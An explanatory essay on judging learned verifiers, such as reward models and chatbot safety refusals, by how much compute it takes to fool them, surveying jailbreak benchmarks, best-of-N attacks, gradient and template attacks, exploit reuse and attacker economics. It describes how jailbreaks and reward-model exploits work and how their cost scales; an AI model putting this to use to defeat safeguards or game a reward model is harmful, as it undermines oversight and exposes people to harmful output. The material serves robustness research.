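# Attacker compute and defender compute as a measure of how robust a learned verifier is

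## What does it mean to measure a verifier by the cost of fooling it?

A learned verifier is a trained model that accepts, rejects or scores an input. Developers use one where no exact rule exists, or where people are too slow and expensive to check everything. A reward model, for example, scores a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. A solution checker reads a mathematical problem and a proposed solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. A safety classifier screens what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. The simplest kind reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it on.

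The error that matters here is false acceptance, where a verifier passes something it should have rejected. An exploit is an input that causes this error. For a solution checker, an exploit is a wrong solution that the checker accepts as correct. For a reward model, it is a poor answer that gets a high score. These answers can turn up without a human attacker, because training a language model on the scores is a search for whatever scores highest. Much of the research on exploits is about chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. The chatbot itself acts as the verifier when it decides whether to accept a request, so a prompt that gets it to comply with a harmful one is also an exploit.

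How hard an exploit is to find depends partly on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate, privately on their own machines, which small changes to an input raise the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, so they have to submit attempts and observe the results. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, regards black-box attacks as more practical and says white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case.

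Developers usually repair a verifier with adversarial training. They search for exploits, label them correctly and train the model on them. The retrained model generally has exploits of its own, so they repeat the process, and each cycle of attacking, retraining and attacking again is called a hardening round. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues hardened a checker of grade-school mathematics this way in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). In each round, they trained the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a second, usually much larger model to write wrong solutions that the checker would score highly. They added those solutions to the checker's training data for the next round. The checker started each round from the same weights, so only the mixture of training data changed.

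The strictest standard for judging whether the hardened checker is good enough comes from the theory of proof systems, where a "prover" tries to convince a "verifier". Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, adopt that theory's definition of soundness, under which a verifier is sound if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no". A single exploit, however obscure, makes the verifier unsound. Kirchner and colleagues consider that standard impractical for neural networks and ask instead for a low rate of false acceptance on adversarial inputs "produced through limited amounts of optimization". Applying this weaker definition requires specifying how much optimization is allowed.

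### What a success rate leaves out

Researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker succeeds within a stated budget. Suppose one solution checker wrongly accepts 1 random attempt in 10 and another wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000. The attacker needs only one acceptance. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives the following success rates.

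| Attempts allowed | Checker that accepts 1 in 10 | Checker that accepts 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99.995% |

An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get the first success, which is 10 for the lax checker and 1,000 for the strict one. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs 7 attempts against the lax checker and 693 against the strict one. An evaluator who allows 10,000 attempts, as in the last row of the table, will miss this hundredfold difference because attackers almost always beat both checkers within that limit.

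Whether the difference matters depends on how much money or time each attempt takes. If an attempt costs one cent, the attacker expects to pay 10 cents or 10 dollars, and neither sum will deter anybody. If an attempt takes an expert an hour, the attacker expects to need either 10 hours or 1,000 hours, which is about half a working year.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of tests of language models. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article at the first request and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If ten attempts are allowed, attacks have a 100% success rate against both models. They add that counting attempts is a crude measure, since one step of an elaborate attack can use far more compute than one step of a simple one.

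### Attack cost, and why a measurement only bounds it from above

Attack cost is the least effort needed to reach a stated success rate, using any attack. Effort may be measured in compute, attempts, training steps, money or hours, so a figure is meaningless without its unit. It also needs a success rate, because an attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance of fooling the strict checker and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

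The definition covers "any attack", but an evaluator can run only a few and report the least compute that a successful one needed. The minimum over a few attacks can never be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the measured figure is an upper bound, sampling error aside. The compute actually needed to fool the verifier may equal that figure or be far lower.

An example from Ehghaghi and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a small openly available language model, with a white-box method that uses the model's weights to optimise a string of characters appended to the request. The attack did not reach a 50% success rate within ten steps, so by their convention the compute needed to reach that rate is infinite. A much simpler attack, which picks at random from eight stock ways of disguising a request, reached 50% with about 21 TFLOPs per prompt (a TFLOP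 is a trillion floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). An evaluator who had run only the white-box attack would have reported an infinite value, which means only that the attack tested did not reach the target rate within the budget allowed.

A defender wants a lower bound on the compute needed to fool the verifier, but testing can only establish an upper bound. The gap between them is often large in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used stronger attacks to beat 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

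Evaluators can check whether an attack is too weak to be informative. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes that they plant a known exploit in a copy of the defence, keep the copy otherwise as close to the original as possible, and run the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted exploit, its failure against the original is poor evidence of robustness. An attack that finds the exploit passes this test, but a stronger attack may still exist. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in testing their own checker, describing the attacks they used as "far from complete".

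### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have long judged systems by how much work it takes to break them. They call the minimum work needed to recover a secret key the *work factor*. Trying every key eventually breaks almost any cipher, so they consider a cipher secure if breaking it would take comfortably more work than a realistic adversary can do.

What counts as a realistic attack depends on how fast the attacker can make attempts. A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Someone typing in a guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, while a computer that tests a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. Breaking a modern cipher takes so many operations that cryptographers state the number in bits. NIST's glossary entry *security strength* defines a strength of S bits to mean that an attacker needs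 roughly 2 to the power S operations. Eighty bits is about 10²⁴ operations, which NIST no longer considers sufficient.

Ehghaghi and colleagues explicitly apply the idea to language models. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks require too many resources for realistic adversaries, and need not aim for perfect robustness. NIST similarly argues that testing models before release can close off enough routes of attack to raise the difficulty beyond the effort or capability of would-be attackers, even though nobody can prove that none remain.

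Cryptographers also work with upper bounds, so the analogy's weak point lies elsewhere. Nobody has proved a large lower bound on the work needed to break a public-key cipher, the kind that lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet. In practice, cryptographers use the cost of the best known attack, which drops when somebody finds a better one. They have confidence in that figure because the ciphers in common use rest on problems such as factoring very large numbers, which mathematicians have studied for decades without finding a method fast enough to threaten those ciphers on ordinary computers. For some ciphers, designers can also prove that breaking the cipher would be about as hard as solving the underlying problem.

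No one has tied the difficulty of fooling a working reward model or safety classifier to a problem of established hardness, and NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms lack security proofs. The measured effort needed to fool a verifier therefore reflects the attacks people have thought of so far, often over months rather than decades. Verifiers also have no equivalent of a cipher's key length, where adding one bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search but adds almost no work for honest users.

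*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that a learned system's robustness can rest on computational hardness for learning tasks that the researchers modified for the purpose. They left open whether the same is possible for a natural task such as image classification. The result is a proof of concept and does not give a reason to trust any verifier now in use.

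Nasr and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the same gap. They distinguish hardness on a cryptographic scale from a defence that takes only a few days on graphics processors to break, and they do not consider a defence truly secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. Their own tests gave the attacker ample compute and checked only whether the defence held, leaving the question of how much compute an attack needs for future work. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that real attackers have budgets and look for a return on them. The disagreement is largely about what an exploit is worth. A day on a cluster is a trivial expense for someone who wants help with a weapon, but a prohibitive one for a spammer who earns a few cents per message. A defence that takes a day on a cluster to break therefore protects only against the spammer, though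 the measurement is informative in both cases.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who call a verifier "expensive to fool" may be comparing the attack cost with any of three things, and the answers can disagree.

One measure compares the compute needed to fool the verifier with the attacker's resources and likely gain, ignoring the defender's compute. Cryptographers make the same comparison with the work factor, and it is the right one for deciding whether a particular adversary has the resources for a particular exploit.

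The ratio of attack compute to training compute is nearly meaningless unless it comes with the number of exploits the attacker needs and how often each one can be reused. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends 10²⁰ FLOP on hardening, and the compute needed to find an exploit rises from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. Finding one exploit still takes only a thousandth of the compute the developer used. But the developer spends that compute once, and attackers spend 10¹⁷ FLOP on every new exploit, so after a thousand exploits the two sides have used the same amount. If a single exploit works on many inputs, or if attackers share it, they need to find fewer exploits and use less compute in total.

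One measure compares the compute an attacker needs to fool the verifier with the compute the defender uses per input. Some defences, such as a larger model or longer reasoning before each verdict, use more compute every time the verifier runs, including on honest inputs. If one input in a million comes from an attacker, doubling the compute per input doubles it for the other 999,999 too. The defender improves on this measure only if the compute needed for an attack rises faster than the compute per input.

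Making a model larger does not always raise the attacker's compute as much as the defender's. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared language models from the same family, Qwen2.5, and found that the attack with stock disguises needed only 2.8 times as much compute against a model about 15 times larger. The larger model takes roughly 15 times as much compute to run per word of output. Part of the gap arises because they also count, as attacker compute, a separate model that judges whether each attempt succeeded, and that judge stays the same size. With the white-box attack, the same increase in model size raised the attacker's compute about 20-fold, slightly more than the defender's.

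Defenders would prefer a filter that uses far less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models no such filter can work. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These hide a message cryptographically so that nobody can read it in much less than a set amount of computing time. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and respond, but a significantly faster filter cannot tell the locked request from an innocent prompt. Cryptographic hardness therefore helps the attacker here. The language model in the proof is a special construction whose behaviour may be contrived, so the theorem does not show that low-compute filters fail for any chatbot on the market. It does rule out a general guarantee that a filter can work with much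 less compute than the model it protects.

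## In what units is an attacker's effort counted?

Researchers count an attacker's effort in attempts, optimisation steps, FLOPs, money or hours of expert work. Each unit measures a different part of that effort, and most leave out the work of inventing the attack.

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Exposure to usage limits, detection and bans | Computing done between attempts, the length of each attempt, the design of the attack | The attacker, an outside tester, the company running the model |
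| Optimisation steps | How far one search has gone | The size of a step, which differs between methods | Whoever runs the search |
| FLOPs | All computation on one scale, whatever the hardware | Human work, bans, hardware limits such as memory | Only someone who knows the size of every model involved |
| Money | Anything that has a price | Whatever the tester does not price, usually labour | Anyone with a price list, at that day's prices |
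| Expert hours | Human search and invention | Machine work, differences in skill | Only someone who records the experts' time |

### Attempts and steps

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting attempts. Every black-box attack has to query the model, companies limit queries and suspend accounts that look abusive, and anyone can count queries, even to a closed model whose FLOPs outsiders can only guess. The paper also objects that a FLOP total combines resources an attacker cannot exchange for one another, since spare compute doesn't help an attacker whose account has been closed.

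In a rerun of 11 published attacks under equal limits on attempts, the ranking of the attacks changed with the limit. One attack uses a second language model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five attempts, while random variations of the request succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 attempts, the random variations succeeded on 96.0% and the tree attack on 91.5%.

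Counting attempts leaves out the work an attacker does beforehand. The automated attack that needed the fewest attempts in the comparison averaged 3.9 per request, but it may rewrite a prompt up to ten times on the attacker's own machine before sending it. Another attack uses eight hand-written templates that present the request as a programming task. It needs no attacking model, and its eight attempts succeeded on 90.7% of requests, averaged over five models. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the count omits the labour of designing the templates. They add that it also omits tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and prices.

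Counting responses understates the attacker's effort most for gradient attacks, which are white-box searches for a string to append to a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran one for 250 optimisation steps with 512 candidate strings per step, then collected a single response for each request. A count of responses treats that search over up to 128,000 candidates as one attempt. Counting the 250 steps describes the search better, but those steps can't be compared with the steps of an attack that rewrites one sentence at a time.

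Two other proposals keep the success rate and add some information about effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lowers the score of each success according to the number of extra queries it took. With the chosen setting, a success that uses the whole query budget still scores 0.8 out of 1. An attack that always succeeds on its last allowed query therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds immediately on 80% of requests and fails on the rest. That penalty seems far too small for a measure of effort. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots the success rate against the mean number of tokens per query. This reveals attacks that use long queries, but an attack that sends a thousand short ones would appear to take little effort.

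### Effort per success

A more direct measure is the attacker's average effort per success. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) calculates this by dividing the average effort per harmful request, including requests that fail, by the success rate. If an attacker spends an average of 8 attempts per request and succeeds on 20% of requests, each success takes 40 attempts. *TRACE* then divides this figure by the figure for the undefended model to show how many times more effort the defence demands.

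Their own defence, a model trained to reason about where a conversation is heading, multiplied the effort per success by 3.1 for one attack and by 122 for another. The second attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7% of 120 requests, so the 122 is based on only two successes. One more success would have made it about 80, and one fewer about 240. The unit of effort was conversation turns for some attacks and separate attempts or search iterations for others, so the multipliers can compare defences against the same attack but cannot rank the attacks.

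Any measure of effort per success also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four less common languages and tried all four on each of 150 combinations of request and model. A check that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, while a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English. The same 600 responses therefore come to about 4 responses per success under the first rule and 150 under the second.

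### Counting floating-point operations

FLOPs put very different attacks on one scale. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used total FLOPs as a hardware-independent measure of the attacker's budget in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Ehghaghi and colleagues later built an evaluation around the idea in *Risk Under Pressure*.

A standard approximation is that running a language model once over some text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 500 tokens uses 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 trillion FLOPs, or 8 TFLOPs. The total for one step of an attack depends on which models have to run.

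- **Template attack.** The target model answers a request in one of the stock disguises, and a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful.
- **Rewriting attack.** An attacking model with 7 billion parameters first reads the previous prompt, the target's answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The target and the judge then run as before.
- **Gradient attack.** The target runs forwards and then backwards to calculate which changes to the appended string look promising. The backward pass takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. The target then runs again to test candidate strings, before it answers and the judge reads the result.

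The attack on a request stops at the first success or after ten steps. For each limit from one to ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken against the average compute spent, which gives a risk–compute curve. They summarise the curve with two measures. *Compute to 50% risk* is the average compute at which the attack has broken half the requests. *Average efficiency* is the risk gained per TFLOP, which can be calculated even if the attack never breaks half. On one model, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50%, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient.

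### Which model looks robust depends on the attack

The experiment tested ten models from three families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100 requests). The table gives the JailbreakBench results as TFLOPs to 50% risk, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The four Tulu3 rows are successive training stages of one model. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further for safety.

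| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, pretrained only | 60.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) |
| after training on example answers | never (34%) | never (40%) | 51.8 (51%) |
| after training on preferences | 482.9 (58%) | 88.6 (74%) | 37.1 (73%) |
| after reinforcement learning | 494.1 (58%) | 83.4 (78%) | 27.3 (88%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 (98%) | 18.2 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |
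| Qwen2.5-3B | 196.6 (79%) | 36.7 (96%) | 14.9 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 482.0 (67%) | 48.3 (94%) | 23.2 (93%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (28%) | 37.6 (96%) | 24.2 (83%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 233.3 (63%) | 59.1 (74%) | 29.4 (84%) |
| Qwen3-8B, using strings found on Qwen2.5-0.5B | never (6%) | not tested | not tested |

Qwen3-4B is more robust than Qwen2.5-7B against the gradient attack but less robust against the rewriting attack. In the Tulu3 rows, the compute needed for the template attack fell steadily as training continued past the first stage, from 51.8 to 27.3 TFLOPs.

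Safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with some attacks and easier with another. On HarmBench, the compute needed rose from 31 to 45 TFLOPs for rewriting attacks and from 21.2 to 24.5 for template attacks. The gradient attack never reached 50% success against the original model, but it reached 50% against the safety-trained one at 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack finds strings that nobody would write. This explanation is plausible but they did not test it. The result for the original model also covers only ten steps of the attack, while Nguyen and colleagues ran their gradient attack for 250.

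Even for one attack on one model, the compute needed depends on the kind of harm. With the template attack on the safety-trained model, compute to 50% risk varied about fivefold between HarmBench's categories of harm. An average across categories can therefore be a poor estimate for an attacker who wants help with one of them, such as cybercrime.

### How much of the increase comes from a bigger model?

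The totals include the judge's compute, as He and colleagues note in describing this method of accounting. The judge has 8 billion parameters, so by the formula it would use 32 TFLOPs to read 2,000 tokens once. Many totals in the table can be lower than that because the judge processes far fewer tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues cut the request to 1,000 characters and the answer to 1,500, and limit the judge's output to 64 tokens. Together with the judge's instructions, this comes to somewhat under 1,000 tokens, or at most about 15 TFLOPs.

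A few totals are lower still, such as the 9.0 TFLOPs for the pretrained Tulu3 model, probably because of interpolation. If nearly every first attempt succeeds, the curve rises from zero to 100% in one step and crosses 50% at half the compute of a single attempt. The model's average efficiency is consistent with this explanation, since it implies about 18 TFLOPs for a near-certain success.

The template attack takes 2.8 times as much compute against Qwen2.5-7B as against Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the target processes 500 tokens and the judge 700 in each attempt, an attempt takes roughly 11.7 TFLOPs against the small model, nearly all of it for the judge, and 18.2 against the large one. On these assumptions, compute per attempt rises by a factor of about 1.6 because the target is larger. The number of attempts rises by the remaining factor of 1.8, and only this increase reflects a model that is harder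 to fool.

Most of the twentyfold rise in compute for the gradient attack comes from the target model's larger size. If the compute per step grew 14- or 15-fold along with the model, extra steps would account for only a factor of about 1.4. The true factor is somewhat higher, because the compute the judge uses in each step stays fixed. The larger model did resist better, since the attack's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but calling it twenty times as robust would mostly reflect its size.

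An attacker has to supply the extra compute for this mechanical increase, as for any other, but the increase protects poorly because the defender has to supply it too and the attacker may be able to avoid it by searching on a smaller model. Boreiko and colleagues had a similar worry when they chose a filter to screen out unnatural prompts. A filter based on a large language model would have made every trial compute-intensive for the attacker, and they feared this would produce "obfuscated security" rather than real robustness. They chose a table of word-pair frequencies instead, so that attacks would still take little compute and researchers would have to find defences that work for other reasons.

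### Money and hours

Money can combine computing, access and labour in one figure, provided all three are priced. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. The estimate is roughly the price per attempt, multiplied by the number of candidate methods tried before one succeeds and by the number of attempts spent testing each candidate. It is adjusted for near-duplicates, so that ten variants of one trick do not count as ten weaknesses.

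The effort required depends considerably on the attacker's strategy, even when the model and its safeguards are the same. Establishing that a candidate is reliable takes about 100 attempts. An attacker who first screens each candidate on eight requests, and drops those that fail on more than half, uses between a tenth and a fifth as much effort as one who tests every candidate in full.

For a model that nobody broke, Timm and colleagues can report only a minimum for the attacker's effort. This lower bound holds only for an attacker who draws candidates at random from the same pool. Experts who chose their own combinations from that pool found universal jailbreaks at a far higher rate per candidate than random search did. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker with a new idea.

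The price covers tokens bought from the model's provider. It leaves out the experts' pay and the work of assembling the pool, which holds 67 techniques adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, along with some the testers developed themselves. Recording hours would count this labour, but a specialist's hour is hardly the same unit as a beginner's. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) treat time and money as exchangeable in their model of cybercrime, but call that assumption simplistic.

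Prices also go out of date. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did a data-extraction task more precisely than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price. If an attack uses a model to write its prompts, its cost in dollars can fall by a similar factor while the defence stays the same. FLOPs are steadier because cheaper chips don't change them, but they also fall when a smaller attacking model becomes good enough.

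### An exploit found once can be used again

All these figures depend on whether the tester includes the search for an exploit or counts only its use. If finding an exploit costs F, each use costs c, and attackers use it n times, the average cost per use is F/n + c. Suppose an expert spends $10,000 worth of time on a template that then costs one cent to send. Someone who tests the finished template will report one cent. If the search is included, the average is $10,000.01 for a single use, $1.01 over 10,000 uses, and two cents over a million.

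Boreiko and colleagues admit that their FLOP count has this flaw, because a ready-made jailbreak registers as an attack of zero FLOPs. The template attack in *Risk Under Pressure* likewise has low totals against every model because it uses disguises that other people had already invented, while the gradient attack has to run its own search each time. The comparison is fair as a guide to what an attacker faces today, since the templates are public, but it is a bad guide to what a defender would gain by blocking them, because the attacker would then have to develop new ones.

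Attackers can also reuse an exploit found on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly downloadable model, and used the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, a model sixteen times the size, as though its weights were secret. Within ten steps, the attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose quickly and then levelled off, so more compute would probably not have helped much. The compute to 50% risk is therefore infinite, but a defender who relied on that figure would be too reassured. Per TFLOP, the reused strings were about five times as efficient on HarmBench as the direct gradient attack on the smaller Qwen3-4B, so they could still be useful to an attacker who needs only one of many requests answered.

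### The attacker's budget and payoff

None of the finite totals in the table would deter an attacker. A rented chip that performs 400 TFLOPs per second in practice and costs $3 an hour would get through the largest, 494 TFLOPs, in a little over a second, for about a tenth of a cent. The table is useful for comparing models and attacks, but a model that takes twenty times as much compute to break is no safer in practice if both amounts are negligible. Timm and colleagues report hundredfold differences in dollars between deployed systems, which come closer to sums that an attacker might notice.

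*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the expected payoff for an attacker who wants money as p × V − C, where p is the chance of success, V the value of succeeding and C the attacker's cost. An attack is worthwhile only if the result is positive. The chance of success depends on what both sides spend. If spending $2 gives a 10% chance of gaining $50, the attacker expects to make $3. If spending $4 raises the chance only to 12%, the expected profit falls to $2, so the attacker does better to spend $2, even though spending $4 would succeed more often.

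Reusing an exploit on more victims increases V. Carlini and colleagues calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the exploit. Criminals have therefore concentrated on software with millions of users, because an exploit for a program with a thousandth of the users costs less to find, but much more than a thousandth as much.

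V may also be smaller than a success rate suggests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić et al. trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where they could check the answers, and then used eight known jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. If a jailbreak left only one answer in twelve correct, the attacker would need twelve times the effort per correct answer, and might not know which answer was correct. Defenders cannot rely on this drop, because *Security Stress Test*, by the safeguard-testing organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

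The formula fits some attackers badly. A terrorist group or a government may value success so highly that no realistic cost makes the payoff negative, so its budget is the only limit. An evaluator can instead fix the budget and estimate how much an attacker could achieve with it. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* does this for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, using curves of performance against cost to find the most effective set-up for each compute budget. It calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" measure.

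## How does success grow with the number of random attempts?

As with the solution checkers earlier, N independent attempts on one request all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that a single attempt works. Across a set of harmful requests, the success rate grows far more slowly with N than this formula suggests, because p varies between requests and is very small for some.

Most of the evidence comes from best-of-N attacks, in which the attacker submits up to N random variations of a request and stops when one draws a harmful answer. No attempt builds on earlier ones, so N measures the attacker's effort, apart from the compute used for each attempt. A developer runs the same kind of search when sampling several answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

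### The power law of 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran the attack on 159 harmful requests against leading models of the time. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request in text and 7,200 in images or speech. Text attacks succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Image attacks succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests across six models, and speech attacks on 59% to 87% across four.

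For most models, the success rate grew with N according to a simple formula, in which log is the natural logarithm:

−log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ

The constant a reflects the success rate of the first attempt, and b reflects how quickly further attempts raise it. When the success rate is high, −log(success rate) nearly equals the failure rate (at 95% success, it is 0.051 and the failure rate is 0.05). The failure rate then roughly follows a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed factor divides the failure rate by a fixed factor. Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models, while a varied widely.

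The attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Those two points imply that the exponent b is about 0.28. If the same curve continued, an attacker would need about 3 million attempts to reach 95%.

The formula also gave usable forecasts. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at the end of the attack, after 7,000 to 10,000 attempts. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and the measured curve for GPT-4o bent slightly away from the straight line in the attacker's favour. Both are early signs that the power law might not be exact.

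Any single success depends heavily on luck. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a variation that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. But within 500 attempts, trying variations succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as resubmitting the original wording did.

### Why the average grows slowly when each request breaks fast

The power law seems to conflict with the formula for a single request. Each additional attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance should fall exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this on the data from Hughes and colleagues and on a second dataset, in which small language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems. In both datasets, each individual task followed the expected exponential, but the average over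 all tasks followed a power law for most models.

Easy requests break within a few attempts, so the ones that remain are harder on average. After N attempts, most of the remaining requests have a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N. The failure rate therefore falls only as fast as the share of all requests with p below about 1/N shrinks as N grows.

To calculate this, let f(p) be the share of requests at each value of p (strictly, the probability density). The average failure rate after N attempts is the integral of (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) over all p from 0 to 1. A common choice for f is the Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves on that interval with density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A smaller α puts more requests close to p = 0. With this choice, the integral has an exact answer:

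average failure = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the expression is approximately Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N⁻ᵅ, so it falls as a power law with exponent α.

The result also holds for distributions other than the Beta. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that failure falls as N⁻ᵇ if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The distribution of easier requests affects the early part of the curve but not the exponent. This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise.

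### A worked case

If α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average p is 1/3 and the share of requests with p below x is √x. So 10% of requests have p below 1/100, and 5% have p below 1/400. The table compares this population with one in which every request has p = 1/3.

| Failed attempts so far | Still unbroken if every p is 1/3 | Still unbroken under Beta(0.5, 1) | Chance that the next attempt on a survivor works, under Beta(0.5, 1) |
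|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% | 4.3% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 400 | practically 0 | 4.4% | 0.12% |
| 1,600 | practically 0 | 2.2% | 0.03% |

An evaluator who makes one attempt per request can't tell the two populations apart. After 100 attempts, the uniform population is completely broken, while 8.8% of the mixed one survives. That share halves each time the number of attempts quadruples, falling to 4.4% after 400 attempts and 2.2% after 1,600.

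An attacker who has failed 100 times on a request has learned that it is probably a hard one, and the next attempt has only a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding (last column). An attacker who can choose among requests would do better to try a different one.

In a mixed population of requests, the average number of attempts needed for a success can also be infinite. This happens when 1/p, the expected number of attempts for a request, is averaged over a Beta distribution with α of 1 or less, even though half of the requests in the worked case break within three attempts. Evaluators have to stop somewhere, so they get a finite average, but it depends on where they stop. With a limit of 100 attempts per request, the attacker in the worked case spends about 18 attempts per success. With a limit of 10,000, the same attack on the same model takes about 178. Whenever hard requests are common enough,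 this problem affects the effort-per-success measure that Miah and colleagues use to compare defences, but not the median or the number of attempts needed for a stated success rate.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts on each of several hundred requests takes millions of queries, so evaluators would like to predict the result from a shorter attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with the Beta distribution. They make n attempts on every request, count the successes on each, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then scale down the failure rate they observed after n attempts:

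failure after N attempts ≈ failure after n attempts × (n/N)ᵅ

If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 20% × √(1/10), or about 6.3%.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats a request as unbreakable if all 100 attempts failed, even though its p may well be 1 in 500. For random variations against GPT-4.1-mini, scored by one of the judges, the true success rate was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

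Using fewer requests increases the prediction error only modestly. Cutting the set from 159 requests to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. The method also works with uneven data, such as a company's logs in which users tried some requests more often than others. With an average of 50 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success at 200 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini to within 6 points.

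They also inverted the formula to estimate an attacker's effort, measured as the number of attempts needed for 95% success. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. This is a fairly easy test, because even the largest true figure is only 2.4 times the 200 attempts in the data.

Nine of the twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Most of the errors were small, but some forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also too low, and underestimating an attacker's success makes a model look safer than it is.

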